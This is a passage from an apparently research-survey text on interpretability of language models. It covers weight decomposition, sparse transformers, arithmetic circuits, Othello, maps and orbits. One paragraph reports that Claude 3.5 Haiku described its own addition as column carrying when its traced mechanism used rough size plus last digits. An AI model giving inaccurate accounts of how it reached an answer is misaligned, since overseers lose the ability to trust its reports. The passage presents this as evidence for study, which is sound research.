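| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, under the usual definition of divergence, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts make the predictions far worse than random guessing.

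Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they don't ask for perfect robustness, because an adversary can also combine tiny accidental effects from parts that are really idle into a large disturbance. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability publication, describes a possible source of such effects. A model that packs many features into a running sum with fewer dimensions than features may acquire "interference weights", which connect unrelated features and are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour. If so, the exact weights contain more than the algorithm, and a correct account of the algorithm could leave some of them out.

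That makes it hard to say when a decomposition has failed. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring a decomposition to be robust to the removals someone might actually want to make, but admit this is not fully satisfying. Whether a decomposition succeeds would then depend on the user's purpose. Blass and colleagues made the same point about judging whether two algorithms are the same.

The method may also have trouble with parts that are always in use. The researchers' online announcement, *Interpreting language model parameters*, says the method is more or less ready for larger models. A reader objected that it relies on each part mattering for only a few tokens, whereas the most important circuits may be active much of the time. One of the researchers replied that VPD did find the pair that attends to recent tokens, which is active almost everywhere, but agreed that it would struggle to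 separate many such circuits in one layer.

### Short weights and short computations

Even a perfect division of the weights might leave out part of the algorithm. The second matrix of the four-input network also splits into two rank-one parts. If a and b are the gaps within the two pairs, one part reads a and writes (a, −a, a, 0), and the other reads b and writes (−b, b, 0, b). The gaps are compared only when ReLU acts on the summed outputs a − b and b − a, so a list of the parts omits the comparison.

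Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation, but they minimise the length of a description of the weights used on each input, which they acknowledge is "merely a proxy measure". Their graphs of the princess sentence don't fully describe the computation either. They show how strongly one part influenced another on that sentence, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graphs alone.

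### Training a network to have few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the network instead. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, all of which were choices between two continuations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well.

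One circuit determines whether a piece of quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text.

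Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough. If this account is right, the model should close a long nested list with only one bracket, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The model did fail on long lists. It also closed a flat list twice when a comment before the list contained unmatched open brackets.

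Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability. For a model of a given size, reducing the number of nonzero weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve both, but Gao and colleagues had not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

The small circuits need the same scrutiny as the six parts for "her". In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, though the real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed only about 10.

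In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and the search for circuits used only sentences with one male and one female name. In such sentences, picking the pronoun that doesn't match the second name also gives the right answer. That shortcut fails when both names have the same gender, and many of the circuits were almost always wrong in those cases, while the full model was right about 81% of the time. Drori attributes these errors to the search rather than to sparse training. Drori's searches also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Using zero gave smaller circuits, but perhaps less accurate ones.

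### Whose algorithm is it?

A circuit in a sparse model describes that model, but people mostly want to understand dense ones. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao considers having to train a new model a drawback, but accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

Some evidence suggests that the findings carry over to dense models. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, which suggests that they average brackets too, though a different method could fail on the same lists. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely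 to write the other mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These tests show that the dense model has a signal for the type of mark and uses it, but not that it computes the signal in the same steps as the sparse model. Training also pushed the two models to match, so some of the agreement was built in.

Parameter decomposition avoids this problem because it starts from the dense model's own weights, but the parts it finds depend on the training objective the researchers choose. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, raise this concern and study single weights instead. They set a weight to zero, find where the model's predictions change, and ask a language model for a short rule that picks out those places. The rule counts only if it also works on new text. They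 found reliable rules for about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, but for only 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. A readable account of a dense model therefore has to regroup its weights, and whoever proposes the groups has to show that they come from the model rather than the method.

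## Do language models add numbers by an algorithm or by many heuristics?

Researchers have sorted the neurons that language models use for arithmetic into interpretable groups in two ways. One treats each neuron as a heuristic, a simple rule that helps with some sums. The other treats the neurons as parts of a compact algorithm that applies one rule to every sum, similar to the way small networks trained on clock arithmetic add angles.

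Both accounts concern sums that a model answers in a single forward pass, without writing out any working. In the main models they cover, a number such as 226 is one token, so the model doesn't receive its digits separately and can't simply add them one column at a time, as children learn to at school.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3. They used interchange interventions to find which components matter for arithmetic. For example, they replaced one component's output on "226 − 68 =" with its output on "21 + 17 =" and measured how far the probabilities moved from the first answer towards the second.

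In the smaller Llama, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those 16 layers were enough to do the task. The model used partly different neurons for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

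To see what a neuron does, the researchers plotted its activation for pairs of numbers from 0 to 300 and listed the number tokens that its outgoing weights favour. They defined five types of rule from the patterns they saw:

| Type of rule | Example of a condition |
|---|---|
| Range | The answer is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The first number leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | The answer has 5 as its tens digit |
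| Equal numbers | The two numbers are the same |
| Several answers (division only) | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons raise the scores of suitable answers directly. Others depend on only one of the two numbers and often supply information to later layers.

Nikankin and colleagues compared the prompts that a rule covers with an equal number of prompts on which a neuron was most active, and counted a match if the two sets overlapped by at least 60%. For neurons that favour answers directly, the ranking of prompts also included how much the neuron favoured the right answer. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. But the labels are loose. One neuron that favours the numbers from 250 to 259 matched the ranges 240 to 270 and 250 to 300, as well as the pattern "5 as the tens digit". Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they may have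 imposed human categories on the model.

They then tested the rules by ablation. When they set all the neurons for one rule to zero, accuracy on prompts the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and fell less on other prompts. In a second test, they chose neurons whose rules applied to each prompt. For "226 − 68 =", these would include neurons for an even first number and for an answer between 150 and 180. Removing them lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply.

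The prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, although the researchers had expected it to fail on prompts that few rules cover. On the prompts it got wrong, the matching neurons together supported the correct answer slightly less.

Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method during training. They examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, when it was first reasonably good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each stage, the neurons that would remain at the end accounted for an average of 79% of all the heuristic neurons' contribution. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so they found no sign of a separate method that worked without the heuristics.

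"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised list of sums. Its ablations show that the neurons linked to heuristic rules matter most where those rules apply. But a neuron that is one part of a larger procedure could also matter most on the inputs that make it most active, so the ablations don't show that the rules are independent.

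### Rough size and last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One works with rough sizes, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "the sum is near 92". The other works with last digits, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to "the sum ends in 5". The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

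This method doesn't require carrying a one, but when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and that this is a separate skill from adding. If so, a model's own account is poor evidence about which algorithm it runs.

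The last-digit feature resembles an entry in a memorised addition table, but the model also uses it outside plain sums, so a heuristic can work like a subroutine that many tasks share. The feature is active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the correct year of publication is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

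Other models may still compute a carry, especially when they produce an answer one digit at a time. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) attributes most wrong digits to errors in an internal carry because those digits are off by one. This inference assumes that the model computes a carry. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that the carry can be read from a model's activations, but that the interventions it tried did not reliably control it. In 64 test pairs, one intervention never produced the full answer that a changed carry would give. The model might have no carry variable, or the researchers might have intervened in the wrong place.

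### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that the models add by a compact algorithm. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nikankin and colleagues studied some of the same models, but under different conditions. GPT-J got 80.5% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums right when instructed to output only a number. It got only 23% right in the other study, which used numbers up to 300 and gave no instruction.

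They propose that a model represents a number a by its position on a line and on four circles:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

T is the period, the number of steps in one full turn of the circle. On the circle with period 10, for example, 6, 16 and 26 are at the same point. A line and one circle together make a helix, a corkscrew shape, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalised helix.

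To test this, they ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced its activations for the first number with activations from a different sum. At the layer where this worked best, it raised the score of the second sum's answer by 8.34. Inserting a reconstruction of those activations built from only the nine values above raised the score by 7.21, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no real effect, so the helix's effect doesn't come merely from having nine adjustable terms.

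The circles may be there to improve accuracy. GPT-J's representations of numbers lie very close to a straight line, but when Kantamneni and Tegmark added positions on that line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, compared with over 80% for the model itself. A small error in position can turn 57 into 58, and a circle with period 2 puts those two numbers on opposite sides.

By their account, attention heads in the middle of GPT-J copy the helices for a and b to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and later layers turn that helix into scores for the possible answers. About 1% of the neurons (4,587) were enough to get 80% of the prompts right. Replacing the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b kept roughly 75% of the performance achieved with the real inputs.

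Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the angle-addition formulas to do the addition itself, but they could not isolate that calculation. The helix for a + b also fits Llama 3.1-8B less well than the other two models. They think Llama probably uses a modified method, partly because the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in a similar model look unlike GPT-J's. They also allow that the trigonometric method may be one of several working together, which is a substantial concession to the heuristic account.

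GPT-J's mistakes don't show whether it uses an algorithm or many heuristics. More than 70% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, which is evidence against a failure to carry. The helix explains these errors better, since numbers 10 apart are at the same point on three of its four circles. But a method that gets the last digit right and the rough size slightly wrong would make the same mistakes.

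### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, which studies Llama 3.1-8B, goes further towards identifying the neurons that do the adding. It argues that the model answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. The model also represents the months on a circle of 12, so it could have moved six steps round that circle instead.

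With January as 1, the model answered every question correctly when the total was 12 or less, but only 55% of questions when the total was higher. If it added by moving around a circle, passing December should be no harder than passing any other month. The circle of 12 also can't be found reliably at the last position until layers 22 to 25, although the answer begins to form there at layer 18.

The main evidence comes from moving activations between tasks. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find the directions that hold the result of each task, then copied the values in those directions from one prompt to another:

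- Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should produce "February". This kind of transfer worked about as often as the model answers comparable month questions correctly. It also worked at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours.
- Copying from "six months after August" into a plain sum should produce 14. The model gave the expected total, or that total plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and the change never made it more likely to name a month.
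- Some questions about months were ones that the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October". In 63% of interventions on these, the transfer revealed the correct total, which here is 30.

The last result suggests that the model often adds correctly and then fails to convert the total into a month. The paper doesn't explain how the conversion works. Alignment searches can produce spurious results, as Sutter and colleagues' parasite features show. But the researchers searched separately for each task, so they did not train the directions to make the transfers succeed.

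They next looked for neurons in layer 18 whose outgoing weights overlapped unusually strongly with the directions they had found for sums. They found 28, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero left it at 86%. Most of the extra errors from zeroing the other neurons came from sums of two large numbers, so the 28 probably leave out some neurons that track rough size.

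The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. As the total increases, each neuron's activity rises and falls with its group's period, and its output changes the model's position on the circle for that period. The neurons in a group have to work together. For "four hours after 18:00", each neuron with period 5 contributes an arrow on the period-5 circle, and the sum of the arrows points roughly at the position for 22.

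Each feed-forward neuron in Llama multiplies two values that it computes from the residual stream. For questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons compute one value mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. The angle-addition formulas use such products, but that doesn't show that the neurons calculate those formulas. In plain sums, both values depend on both numbers, so the calculation is harder to separate into steps.

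The researchers also tried to control the answer by moving the model's position on the circles. If they change the total for "four months after March" from 7 to 6, the answer should change from July to June. This worked on average in all four tasks, even though they had located the circles using only plain sums. But they had to make the values on the circles ten times as large as normal. Even then, it worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". *Arithmetic in the Wild* takes this to mean that the circles at layer 18 may not fully determine what later layers do. Activations that large are also unlike those in a normal run, so the results are weaker evidence of how the model usually adds.

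### Adding 6 and 8 in both ways

The two accounts look much more alike in a worked example. Suppose a model has to add 6 and 8 using three heuristics. Both numbers are even, so the answer is even. Dividing 6 by 5 leaves a remainder of 1 and dividing 8 by 5 leaves 3, so dividing the answer by 5 must leave 4. An even number with that remainder ends in 4. If a rough estimate puts the answer between 10 and 19, it must be 14.

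In the Fourier account, which builds the answer from waves, each circle instead gives every possible answer c the score cos(2π(14 − c)/T). The table uses four of the periods found in Llama and assumes that they count equally, which is a simplification:

| Possible answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 20 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 13 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
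| 9 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| 34 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 3.31 |
| 114 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The column for period 2 is the rule about even numbers. Llama has two neurons for this rule, and when the researchers set both to zero, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours. We would expect this from the table, because without that column 13 scores 2.26 and 14 scores 3, which is much closer than before.

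The column for period 5 plays the same role as the remainder rule, but less strictly, since 13 still gets some credit for being close. The columns for periods 20 and 100 play the same role as the rough size. The totals 14 and 114 tie because all the periods divide 100, and this tie may explain why Llama sometimes gave a total 100 too high. The linear part of Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix could break the tie.

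### What would separate the accounts?

For a single neuron, the accounts often don't conflict at all. Consider a neuron whose activity follows a wave with period 5 and peaks when the answer leaves 4. The fifth of all sums that make it most active are exactly the sums that leave 4, so it would match the remainder rule perfectly under the 60% test. The reverse is also true. A strict rule that gives 1 when n leaves 4, and 0 otherwise, equals

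1/5 + (2/5) · cos(2π(n − 4)/5) + (2/5) · cos(4π(n − 4)/5)

Any rule about remainders is a sum of waves in this way, so finding waves in a model is not enough to show that it runs a Fourier algorithm. Waves are also very common in the number representations of language models, according to *Convergent Evolution* (2026). But when its researchers trained models from scratch to add single-token numbers, several strategies were possible, and the representations that emerged varied with the optimiser, the method used to update the weights.

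The accounts disagree about how the neurons are organised. If the rules form a bag of heuristics, each one helps independently, and some remainders might have many neurons while others have none. If the model runs a Fourier algorithm, the neurons with one period jointly compute a position on a circle, and they must cover the circle evenly enough to work for every total. The arrows in Llama's layer 18 support the Fourier account for that layer. But Nikankin and colleagues found thousands of important neurons across 16 layers of a similar model, including one for subtraction that responds when the answer is divisible by 8. That rule has no obvious role in a set of circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

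One test would be to replace the neurons with idealised versions, first as strict rules and then as waves, and see which keeps the model more accurate on sums not used in the fitting. Kantamneni and Tegmark did something close to the wave half of this test. But their formula has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, or about 124,000 for all 4,587 neurons, so it could fit well even if the neurons didn't share a compact algorithm. A fairer test would make all neurons with the same period share one circle, and would give the strict rules as many adjustable numbers as the waves.

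Another test would move the model's activations to a point on the period-5 circle that no whole number occupies, such as halfway between remainders 3 and 4. If later layers use the position as an angle, both remainders should gain equally, and moving the point slightly should shift the balance smoothly. If later layers apply strict rules, the preferred answer should stay the same as the point moves, then jump. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports similar steering experiments, but only with whole-number targets, and a convincing version would have to work without multiplying the activations by ten.

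## Do language models rely on heuristics outside arithmetic?

Heuristics are hard to distinguish from a compact algorithm in arithmetic. Researchers have looked for the same distinction in games, maps, orbits and units of measurement. In two other tasks, they have found procedures that look general.

### Othello

In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board. A player may place a disc on an empty square only if a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line runs from that square across one or more of the opponent's discs to one of the player's own. The discs in between then become the player's.

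Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million weights, on lists of random legal moves to predict which moves could come next. Probes can read the state of each square from the model's activations, and editing the activations to represent a different board makes the model predict moves that are legal on that board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report that seven language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, also learned the board layout when trained on Othello.

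So the network seems to compute the board position first, then use it to find the legal moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) examines how it does both. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and many neurons respond to a small group of patterns that all allow the same move. In layers 4 to 6, such neurons detected 75.2% of the patterns almost perfectly. Ablating a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move its patterns allow by 1.5% on average and barely affected other squares.

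The network also seems to work out the board from local rules, some of them unreliable. One rule is that if a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. When this rule gives a wrong answer, later layers usually correct it. The researchers' best guess is that the network uses only a set of independent heuristics, though they can't rule out that it also uses a short algorithm.

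Readers of the report pointed out that the obvious procedure, replaying the game, can take 60 steps in a row, but the network has only eight layers. Applying many rules at once may therefore be close to the best the network can do.

### Streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each route was written as a start, a destination and a list of moves such as "N" or "SW". Nearly all the moves the models predicted were legal turns, and a model trained on shortest paths found the shortest path for 97% of new trips.

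They argue that legal moves are weak evidence of an internal map. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 each. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions without any information about the board.

They therefore used two stricter tests. The first takes two partial routes that have reached the same place and share a destination, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The shortest-path model passed 10% of the time, and a model trained on random routes passed 50%. The second test forces detours by replacing some of the model's moves with the legal move it ranks lowest. With 1% of moves replaced, the shortest-path model completed 66% of trips, and with 10% replaced, it completed 6%. The random-route model still completed 51% with 75% replaced.

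Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the models had a coherent map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-route model and found one. They could reliably read the current intersection from the model's internal state for 99.6% of intersections. When they changed the model's internal position to a different intersection, it usually chose the right move from there. The model also has a "goal compass", a circular representation of the direction to the destination.

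The model fails mainly because it loses track of which intersection it is at. It represents thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so when the signal for the right one is weak, the signal for a wrong one can override it. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the share of trips without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. In the two models trained on shortest paths or noisy versions of them, however, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, so the earlier conclusion still looks right for those two.

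### Orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance.

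Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned piecemeal heuristics. But predicting positions doesn't require calculating forces. Kepler described orbits as ellipses long before Newton explained them. Fitting an ellipse to past positions and continuing along it is also a compact procedure.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found signs of both methods in transformers they trained on simpler orbits. When a model was given 100 past positions, a probe recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. When it was given only two, the reverse was true. The results show that a network can lack the algorithm researchers had in mind and still have a compact one, though the evidence comes only from probes and doesn't show that the 2025 model fitted ellipses.

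### Comparing quantities

Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m? Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, put questions like this to seven open models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The correct answer depends on the sign of the margin

log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the units. With logarithms to base 10, the numbers in the example contribute 1.96 and the units −2. The margin is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. The models did well when the margin was large and badly when it was close to zero.

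The researchers then tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer, using different sets of facts about the two quantities. The table shows the share of the variation each set explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths:

| Facts used for the prediction | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The exact margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities converted to one scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
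| The exact differences between the numbers and between the units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The crudest facts were the best predictors, especially for close pairs. This is good evidence that the model doesn't simply convert the units and compare the results.

Sasaki and colleagues define a heuristic as a comparison rule, based on simple cues, that gives the wrong answer for at least one pair of quantities. They use "bag of heuristics" for an account that explains a model's behaviour by combining several of these rules, for instance in a weighted sum. They add that such an account doesn't uniquely identify the model's mechanism.

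By this definition, a combination of heuristics can be exact. Judging by the numbers alone is a heuristic, and so is judging by the units alone, but adding the two logarithmic differences with equal weight gives the exact margin. In their second experiment, they used distributed alignment search to find the two differences in the model's activations. Swapping these differences changed the answer as predicted about 90% of the time, more often than swapping converted quantities did. But they calculated the predicted answers by adding the two differences, which is the correct rule, so the swaps suggest that the model handles numbers and units separately but don't show that it combines them incorrectly. The evidence for incorrect combination is in the table.

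### Two general procedures

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it can't see directly how full a line is. They found that the model adds up the lengths of the tokens to get a running count of characters, which it represents as a position on a curve. Attention heads then transform the curve to help predict the break.

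Features in each family respond to different sections of the curve, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to particular locations. Together, the features track one quantity, although a single feature could be mistaken for a range heuristic like the ones researchers found in arithmetic.

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, analysed a small transformer that learns made-up instructions from examples in its prompt. Suppose A means red, B means blue and D means pink, and the prompt shows that "B S D" produces "pink blue pink". What should "A S B" produce? The circuit they found takes three steps:

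- It replaces the colours in the example with the positions of their symbols. Pink comes from the third symbol and blue from the first, so the pattern is third, first, third.
- It matches the new symbols to those positions, with A first and B third.
- It follows the pattern with the new symbols, which gives "blue red blue".

The same steps work for any instruction that rearranges its inputs, and the circuit doesn't need to store what S means. The network was 94% accurate on 2,000 new combinations of symbols and instructions. This is a modest example of the systematic behaviour that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought connectionists had to explain. The researchers studied only attention heads and pruned redundant ones, so the three steps may not be all the network does.

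### What "heuristics, not an algorithm" denies

A bag of heuristics is a finite list of definite rules and a way to add up their contributions and choose the highest total. That is an algorithm in the broad sense used by Gurevich and others. When researchers say that a model uses heuristics instead of an algorithm, they can only sensibly mean that no single short rule covers every input, because the model still computes its answers by definite steps.

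Separate heuristics can be hard to distinguish from a compact algorithm carried out in parallel. A reader of the Othello report gave the example of a circuit that adds binary numbers in a fixed number of steps, using many simple logical operations in parallel. Each operation looks like an isolated local rule, but a short recipe generates the whole circuit for numbers of any length. The reader suggested that a network's heuristics may also be a compact algorithm if a short recipe generates them.

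The 1,036 Othello patterns do have such a recipe, which is the rule for a legal move. In a row of eight squares, there are 21 ways to place an empty square, one or more opposing discs to its right, and then a disc of one's own. The eight rows and eight columns, with two directions in each, give 21 × 16 × 2 = 672 patterns, and the diagonals give the other 364. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, similarly describes a set of rules for flipping discs with a single template, which is filled in with a tile, a direction and a number of discs.

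But to reproduce Othello-GPT's predictions, we would need to know not only the recipe for the patterns but also how its neurons group them, how much each one contributes and when the unreliable rules cause wrong predictions. Nobody has shown that these details have a short description. Some may affect only the network's rare mistakes, in which case a short description that omits them could still fit the network very closely.

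### How to measure the difference

Many studies report coverage, the share of neurons or patterns that match a list of rules. High coverage means that the list is fairly complete, but not that the rules are independent, because the parts of the adding circuit would also match simple rules. If coverage is low, the model may use an algorithm that the researchers missed.

Failure on new inputs matters more to a model's users, but it doesn't measure compactness either. Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested an Othello network trained, like Othello-GPT, on random games. It still completed 97% of games legally when they replaced half its moves with the legal moves it ranked lowest. Othello-GPT's top prediction is illegal about 0.01% of the time, while Tang and colleagues' network, which has a readable three-step circuit, gets 6% of its problems wrong. A compact algorithm can also be the wrong one, as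 in the sparse model that averages its open brackets and fails on long lists. A network can also have a good map and still fail because it loses track of its position, as the random-route model does.

Description length is the best way to test the claim that a network is a "bag of heuristics". The descriptions compared must predict the network's behavior equally well, including its mistakes, and any table of exceptions must count toward a description's length. This comparison can show that a short description exists, but it can't rule one out, since someone may find one later. The claim is therefore usually provisional. It is most convincing when the proposed heuristics also predict which inputs will cause errors, as the number and unit cues do for close comparisons.

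### Written reasoning

Most of this evidence comes from small or open models that answer in a single forward pass, where the number of layers limits how many steps they can perform in sequence. A model that writes out its reasoning can build on what it has already written, so it could, for example, replay an Othello game move by move.

Sasaki and colleagues looked at a few answers from a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons in writing. When asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first length to 45.97 mm and chose correctly. The heuristics they found in single-pass answers may therefore be weak evidence of how models in the same family behave when they can write out their reasoning.

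A model can reason in written steps and still not use a consistent method. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 could write out its reasoning about who sits where in a row of three seats. It solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated further statements consistently in only 21% of cases. GPT-4 is an old model, and none of these studies establishes a limit on what current frontier models do when they reason over many written steps.

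## Do circuit findings state algorithms or summarise the implementation?

Researchers who say that a model follows a short procedure, or a bag of heuristics, usually base the claim on many smaller findings about its parts. Some findings are about where something happens, for example that a certain attention head matters when a model chooses between "is" and "are". Some are about what the model represents, for example that a direction in its activations encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. Others are about the steps the model takes to reach its answer. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give an example of such steps for the same task, in which the model locates the subject, identifies its number, and then finds the matching number for the verb.

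A list of steps is clearly an algorithm, or part of one. Findings about representation are harder to place because they usually combine two claims. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) separate the vehicle, which is the internal state that carries information, from its content, which is what the information is about, and note that researchers use "feature" for both. In the example, the direction is the vehicle and the number of the subject is the content. Marr put the choice of representation at the algorithmic level, but he meant choices such as Arabic or Roman numerals, not where the machine stores a numeral.

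### The indirect-object circuit, sentence by sentence

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their summary has an entry for each type of head. For the three main types, the first sentence gives a step, and the rest mostly says where the heads act and what they write:

| Claim, in paraphrase | Kind |
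|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads identify words that have already appeared | Step |
| They act at the second "John" and attend mainly to the first | Where |
| They write the position of the first "John" | What is represented |
| S-inhibition heads remove repeated names from the name movers' attention | Step |
| They act at the end of the sentence, attend to the second "John" and write into the name movers' queries | Where |
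| Name movers output the remaining name | Step |
| They act at the end of the sentence and attend to earlier names | Where |
| They copy the names they attend to | Step |

The entries for the minor types are harder to classify. The one for previous-token heads covers both place and content. Induction heads add a second way of finding the repeated name but no new step, and the entry for backup name movers describes what the model does after damage. Wang and colleagues also speculate that the negative name movers help the model hedge, which would reduce the penalty when it is wrong. This claim about purpose belongs at Marr's computational level.

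The evidence is better for claims about where heads attend than for claims about how their weights work. The duplicate-token heads attend to earlier copies of a word even in random text. But Wang and colleagues didn't have time to check whether these heads' weights really compare words and copy positions, and they don't understand why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

### Running the same procedure in another network

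We can test whether a statement describes the algorithm or the implementation by asking whether it would still be true of a network that carried out the same procedure with different weights or a different architecture. This is stricter than asking whether the statement would still be true if the network ran on another chip, since the whole tensor description passes that test.

In the statement "heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy the name to the output", the first number in each label gives the layer and the second gives the head. The statement fails because it would become false if we reordered the heads within a layer, as we did with the hidden units of the four-input network. A less trivial example comes from GPT-2 medium, a larger model in the same family. In a preliminary study, Wang and colleagues found that a few of its heads directly affect the answer, as in the small model, but that not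 all of them attend to the two names.

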